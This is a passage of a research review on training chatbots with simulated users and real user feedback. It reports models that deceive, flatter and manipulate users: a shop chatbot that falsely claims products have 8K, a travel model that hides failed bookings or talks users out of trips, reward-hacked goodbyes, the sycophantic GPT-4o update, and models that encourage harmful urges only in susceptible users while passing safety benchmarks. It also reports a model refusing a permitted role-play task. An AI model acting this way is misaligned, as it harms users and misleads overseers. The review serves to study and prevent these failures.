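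The results may not conflict. The interval for the plain simulator extends to 54.9%, so a small benefit is possible, and CollabLLM's lead in average ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. The newer study gives good evidence that a more realistic simulator helps with one reward and one assistant. CollabLLM's study tests all the parts of its method together, so it can't show how much the simulator contributed.

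### Taking the reward from the simulated user

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, one model writes the user's messages and others judge the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains simulators to do both jobs. Before each follow-up message, the simulator writes an evaluation of the assistant's last reply from the user's point of view, which the assistant doesn't see. The evaluation contains a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgment of whether the assistant followed the instruction, a label for the user's reaction (criticism, praise or neutral) and, unless the reaction is neutral, a few words of feedback.

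The hidden evaluation can capture dissatisfaction that the user doesn't express. In one example, a user asks for a script that uses the tool awk but gets one that uses grep. The user says it works and asks how to run it every night. The message contains no complaint, but the evaluation records the ignored instruction with a score of 3.

WildChat doesn't include users' private opinions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from what each user wrote next. It produced about 239,000 evaluations, of which 85% were neutral, 14% critical and 1% positive. Its instructions limited it to what a person could notice at a glance, so a hidden factual error may not count against the assistant.

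The team compared the simulators' ratings with human ratings of the assistant in 909 conversations about maths or document writing. The average rating from the trained 4-billion-parameter simulator correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.38 for the trained simulator and 0.34 for the prompted model, a difference that could be due to chance. After training, the small simulator agreed with people about as well as the large one did, but the agreement was still modest.

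The team then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in conversations of up to three turns. The reward was the average rating per turn, which came either from the simulator or from an outside judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All the simulators used 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models:

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met on WildBench | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% | – |
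| Role-playing | Outside judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Role-playing | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Learned, without evaluations | Outside judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Learned, with evaluations | Outside judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Learned, with evaluations | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.5 |

Removing the outside judge more than halved the computation without lowering the score. But most of this saving doesn't require training the simulator to evaluate, since ratings from the ordinary role-playing model worked almost as well. Using a smaller outside judge was not a good way to save computation, because the score reached only 34.8% with a 3-billion-parameter judge, even with the best simulator.

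Naous and colleagues describe these results as consistent with those of Suh and colleagues. The methods rank in the same order in both studies, but the differences between them vary in size. Here, role-playing achieved almost all of the available gain. In the earlier study, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, role-playing with real openings raised the WildBench score by 4.3 points and the learned simulator raised it by 9.4.

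The length of the simulated conversations is one possible reason. With a real opening and three turns, the simulator writes only two messages that the assistant has to answer, compared with up to four in the earlier study. Unrealistic behaviour therefore has fewer messages in which to build up. The judges and training settings also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

The published margins of error come from sampling replies three times from each trained model. They don't account for variation between training runs, so differences of about a point between methods may be chance. The team also didn't test any of these assistants with people. If the same simulator plays the user and rewards the assistant, and it misrepresents what users want, it would both steer the conversation wrongly and reward the assistant for following.

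### Simulators built for training agents

Agents that use tools on a customer's behalf need simulated users who are about as difficult as real ones. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of a set of customer-service tasks with real users, 82% to 84% when leading assistant models played the customer, and about 48% when two small untrained Qwen models did. An agent trained with customers who are too easy can earn rewards for habits that would fail with real people.

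MIMESIS is a pair of learned user simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Phan and colleagues first trained them on 21 million examples of what people wrote next in a conversation, then on 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. This second stage taught the simulators to write a private thought before each message. The final stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which teaches thirteen awkward behaviours, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements late, or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

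The reward for an awkward behaviour is

(2 × expression + 1.5 × timing + naturalness + 0.5 × consistency) / 5.

The four scores cover whether the behaviour occurs, whether it comes at a suitable moment, whether the conversation sounds natural, and whether it fits the facts of the task. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of showing it, for instance by saying it will now act like a frustrated customer. The larger model did this in 41% of conversations at first, but this had largely stopped within 50 training steps. A third of the examples call for no awkward behaviour, so the simulator doesn't become difficult all the time.

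With the larger MIMESIS model as the customer, the agent's success rates at different levels of task difficulty were close to those with real users. The average difference was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as an agent in five environments, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion. They tested it in those five and three new ones, with nine user simulators not used in training. The agent's average overall score was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine test simulators.

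However, the improvement varies by environment. When the published results are averaged over the nine simulators, the score in the FunctionGym environment rose from 6.3 with GPT-5.5 to 20.5 with MIMESIS, but customer service rose only from 14.1 to 15.6 and travel planning from 13.3 to 13.8. In the persuasion environment, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user on all 672 turns, so every agent scored zero with it regardless of ability.

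The simulator's private thoughts can also provide turn-level feedback. After a conversation, a coaching model reads a reply, the simulator's thought about it and the follow-up, and writes a note on how to improve the reply. A copy of the agent then recalculates the probability of each token with the note in its prompt, much as SDPO does with the follow-up. If Δ is the change in a token's log-probability, the additional loss is

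−average of [ sigmoid(5Δ) × log p(token) ].

A token that the note makes more probable (Δ = 0.34) gets a weight of 0.85, one that it leaves unchanged gets 0.5, and one that it makes much less probable (Δ = −1.79) gets almost none. The agent therefore learns less from tokens that the note makes less probable. Unlike SDPO, this loss never directly lowers a token's probability, so any penalty has to come from the ordinary GRPO reward. Adding this feedback raised the average overall score from 29.5 to 31.1, with gains for all nine test simulators.

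MIMESIS can also simulate users who are more difficult than real ones. In one retail task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The real participant asked why the assistant needed a name and postcode, then gave both. Playing the same customer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them without hesitation, while the larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and asked to be transferred. An agent trained with many such customers might give up on people who only wanted an explanation. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their trained agents with people.

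### Can developers limit overfitting to a simulator?

Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulations from real conversations at any turn, not only the first, and continuing them for just a few turns. A short simulation gives the simulator less opportunity to drift from realistic behaviour. But if it ends too soon, it leaves out the later benefit of asking a clarifying question. In CollabLLM's experiments, simulating more turns ahead generally worked better.

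Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without simulating any turns, using single replies to real WildChat histories and the same judges. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the learned simulator, and it beat all the assistants trained by role-play. This weakens the case for simulation, though training on single replies has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to real histories. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulator. The human study did not include the assistant trained without a simulator, so it is unclear whether people would notice the benefit of simulating.

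Starting from real histories also brings back the covariate shift that REFUEL was designed to avoid, because another model wrote the assistant's earlier replies.

Another remedy is to keep retraining the simulator. A learned simulator is trained on people's responses to older assistants, and as the policy changes, the assistant's replies may become unlike anything in that data. Developers could release each new version to some users and update the simulator with their messages, but simulation was meant to reduce the need for such human data. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also treats the simulator as a model to train, to bring it closer to real users. According to the paper, an uncalibrated simulator may agree with the assistant's errors, and the policy can then exploit that agreement.

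Constant retraining may not be necessary. The assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' first learned simulator scored about as well with the second, whose data came from later conversations with newer models. But all the conversations came from WildChat, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of users.

Testing with unfamiliar simulators takes the fewest resources of these measures, and it exposes a policy that succeeds only with the simulator used in training. It works best when the test simulators learned from people and the judges are also new. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the unfamiliar learned simulator correctly ranked the assistant trained with a learned simulator above the other two that people tried. But the tests still used the training judges, and they showed a gain of about 12 points for the assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator, which people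 did not notice. Adding more simulators doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Phan and colleagues warn that models from different families may share the same biases.

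## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please users?

Replacing simulated users with real ones removes the simulator's biases, but a model can also learn to exploit the habits of real people. A user's reaction shows how a reply came across, but it may become clear only later whether the reply helped. Whether the user comes back is a separate question from both.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated shop. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on customers' immediate ratings says that two of the shop's three models have it, though neither does. The customer buys the wrong television and leaves the chat pleased. If they don't notice the mistake, they may well come back to buy something else. A customer who learns that the shop has no 8K television is less pleased and has no reason to return, but has kept their money.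 In this case, both the immediate rating and the number of return visits favour the chatbot that gave false information.

### Training on "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test Meta ran of training on immediate reactions. The test used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one.

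The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to stay. Users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that sending hearts makes people stay, since people who already like the chatbot may be more likely to do both.

A small Llama 3 model learned from a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta measured among users. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

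Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million messages:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
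| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% gain is about 280 more hearts per million replies. Helpfulness and safety both scored worse after training, although the paper's summary says they were maintained. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell 16%, but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. If the usual preference formula holds, the 0.25-point gap means a baseline reply would beat an aggressive one about 56% of the time.

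The model's goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" It answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been, and it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

Both trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Many of the dropped questions were probably stock phrases such as "How can I help you further?" But a model that learns to avoid closing questions may also stop asking what the occasion is before it writes Maria's speech.

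Meta's later work uses such reactions more cautiously. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict five user reactions, including a heart and another message within ten minutes. They used only the predictions for another message and a thumbs-up, and only to select replies for the model to imitate. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question. The main reward came from annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were.

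That reward could also be exploited. According to the reward model, the twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta released it, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This catches a model that satisfies the reward model without engaging people, but the team measures success by engagement, so it would miss a model that engages people without helping them.

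### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or flatter users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping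 sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. Its automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was very unlikely to expose the sycophancy because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained on users' approval is likely to do well on all of these. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when such trials look good.

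More details come from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the trial preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time.

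Measuring return visits probably doesn't solve the problems with relying on short-term ratings. OpenAI argues that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is surely true of many. But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, flattered users less, and some complained that it was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

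The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved in the training said this was a large part of why the model was popular, but early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

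### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

On average, people only slightly prefer replies that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much replies in three preference datasets agreed with users' claims. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference is reasonable, because it often appears where the user is right.

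When users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. This difference matters for training on user reactions because Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, much as ChatGPT users do when they give a thumbs-up.

Even a weak average preference for sycophantic replies can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-reward replies. In a hypothetical example, 20% of a model's replies flatter the user, but 40% of its highest-reward replies do. Training the model to imitate its highest-reward replies would push the share of flattery from 20% towards 40%.

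Giving a model information about the user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Methods such as RLHI, which put a persona in the prompt, may therefore encourage sycophancy even when the persona is accurate.

### Singling out susceptible users

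A model that knows something about its users can also please each of them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users. They used KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs ratings without needing pairs of replies to compare. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users' feedback, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini did.

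| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Travel booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or question the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | Trying the act and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

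The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it.

In the therapy setting, the team then made most users sensible. Only users whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage those urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned to do this when the groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

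A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose 98% of users are sensible and rate good advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.2, while the other 2% are susceptible and rate good advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.788. One that gives susceptible users encouragement and everyone else good advice averages 0.802. Training favours the second model, but a developer watching average satisfaction would see almost no change.

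Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiments cannot show how many real users would do the same. They also call the setting with risky acts unrealistic. The argument depends only on a small minority of real users reacting this way and on whether they can be identified from their messages.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model learned most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it scored better on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

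GPT-4o-mini also checked conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to ask questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter did not flag such questions, even though a user who gives up the trip never finds out that the booking failed.

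Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the changes. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original, because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning was also unreliable as a check, because when asked to reason before replying, the model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

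### Why looking further ahead can reward changing the user

The question about the weather works by changing what the user wants. Rewarding a model for the user's immediate reaction already gives it an incentive to influence how the user judges its reply. If the reward includes later reactions, the model also gains by making the user easier to please.

Suppose the booking tool has failed and the model can either ask for another detail or question whether the trip is a good idea. In this example, with invented scores, the user's immediate reaction to being asked for a detail scores 0.5, but the user discovers the failure at the next turn and the score drops to 0.2. Questioning the trip scores only 0.4 at first, but the next reaction averages 0.7 because users who drop the plan have nothing to complain about. Training on the immediate reaction favours asking for a detail, while training on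 the sum of both reactions favours questioning the trip, by 1.1 to 0.7.

CollabLLM uses the same calculation to reward clarifying questions, but its task-success score depends on the user's original goal, so the model can't raise that score by talking the user out of the goal. Rewards based on hearts, ratings or return visits lack this safeguard because they aren't tied to the original goal.

The evidence covers only short conversations. The booking and risky-act settings lasted two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They expect the problem to grow as methods for long conversations improve. This prediction follows from the incentive to please users, but it remains untested.

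### Asking for the rating after the consequences

Liang and colleagues propose that evaluators give their judgement only after learning what happened. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates the consequences so that nobody has to experience them.

In the simulated shop, the chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, while the customer relies on what the chatbot says. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, who talks to chatbots from two shops and decides what to buy. The customer judges which service was better only after learning whether the chosen product meets its requirement. Ten thousand of these judgments serve as preference pairs for DPO or as training data for a reward model for PPO. The comparison model is trained on judgments the customer makes before learning the outcome.

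The team uses a utility score to measure how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438 and the customer pays $1,860 for a different 8K television, the score is 0.77.

Training Llama-2-7B with PPO on immediate judgements produced nearly perfect satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing. Training with RLHS produced satisfaction of 0.41 and a low but positive utility of 0.18.

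Liang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots and made a decision. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
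| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same, though one chatbot served its users much worse. This is strong evidence for delaying the ratings, at least in a task where the outcome is soon clear and people agree on what counts as success.

In the version tested on people, customers learn only how the product they bought turned out, so a chatbot can still gain by leaving out the alternatives. In one example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained with RLHS mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it had the racks, so they had no reason to complain.

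### What if the predicted consequences are wrong?

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can tolerate some wrong predictions. People who rate a chatbot immediately have to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence their guess. In RLHS, a separate simulation predicts the outcome without using the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot praises a television, the customer may still be persuaded to buy it, but the praise can't change how good the television is in the simulation.

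To test this, the team replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicts outcomes less accurately. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate judgements.

This shows that the method can work with a weaker simulator, but a consistent error is more dangerous than scattered ones. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every cheap television will last for years, simulated customers will be happy with cheap televisions, and the chatbot will learn to recommend them. It can steer people towards whatever the simulator overrates without making any false claims. The shop experiment provides little evidence about this risk, because a list of features is enough to determine whether a television has 8K resolution. Predicting how leaving a job would turn out for someone is far more uncertain.

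The paper's theorem does not cover wrong predictions either. It concerns how much the evaluator misses by seeing only the first N steps of what follows, and bounds the resulting error in comparing two conversations by

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later consequences count for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards from 0 to 1, the bound is 9 if the evaluator sees no further steps and about 0.05 after 50. Seeing more of the future therefore helps, provided that the simulated future is accurate.

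### Limiting what a reaction can teach

Combining user reactions with other rewards works best when they all apply to the same reply. In Meta's experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so replies scored for predicted hearts were not also scored for helpfulness, and a needless goodbye went unpenalized. Han and colleagues suggest that future work count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A reply that says goodbye in answer to a greeting would then get no credit for hearts. Safety also needs its own check, because some users praise a model for complying with a jailbreak.

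Developers can also limit the weight of reactions. FACA, for example, gives them half the weight of the verified outcome. A small weight slows the learning of bad habits but may not prevent it. Even with a weight of 0.1, Meta's moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline.

Checking the outcome gives more protection where a record exists. An airline's database shows whether a booking went through, so a false claim of success would earn no reward. The check should use the goal the user started with, because otherwise a model could pass by talking the user out of the trip. This kind of check isn't possible for a conversation about a personal crisis, which leaves no such record.

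An LLM judge that replaces the user can still favour agreement if its instructions do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and again with instructions that played them down. The first version agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. They had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

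Tests for sycophancy also need to separate flattery from justified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 messages, each labelled with whether the user's claim deserves correction, how open the user seems to disagreement and how much is at stake. A test like this could have revealed the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update before its release. It might still miss a model that misbehaves only with a few users, so Williams and colleagues recommend that developers also inspect replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.
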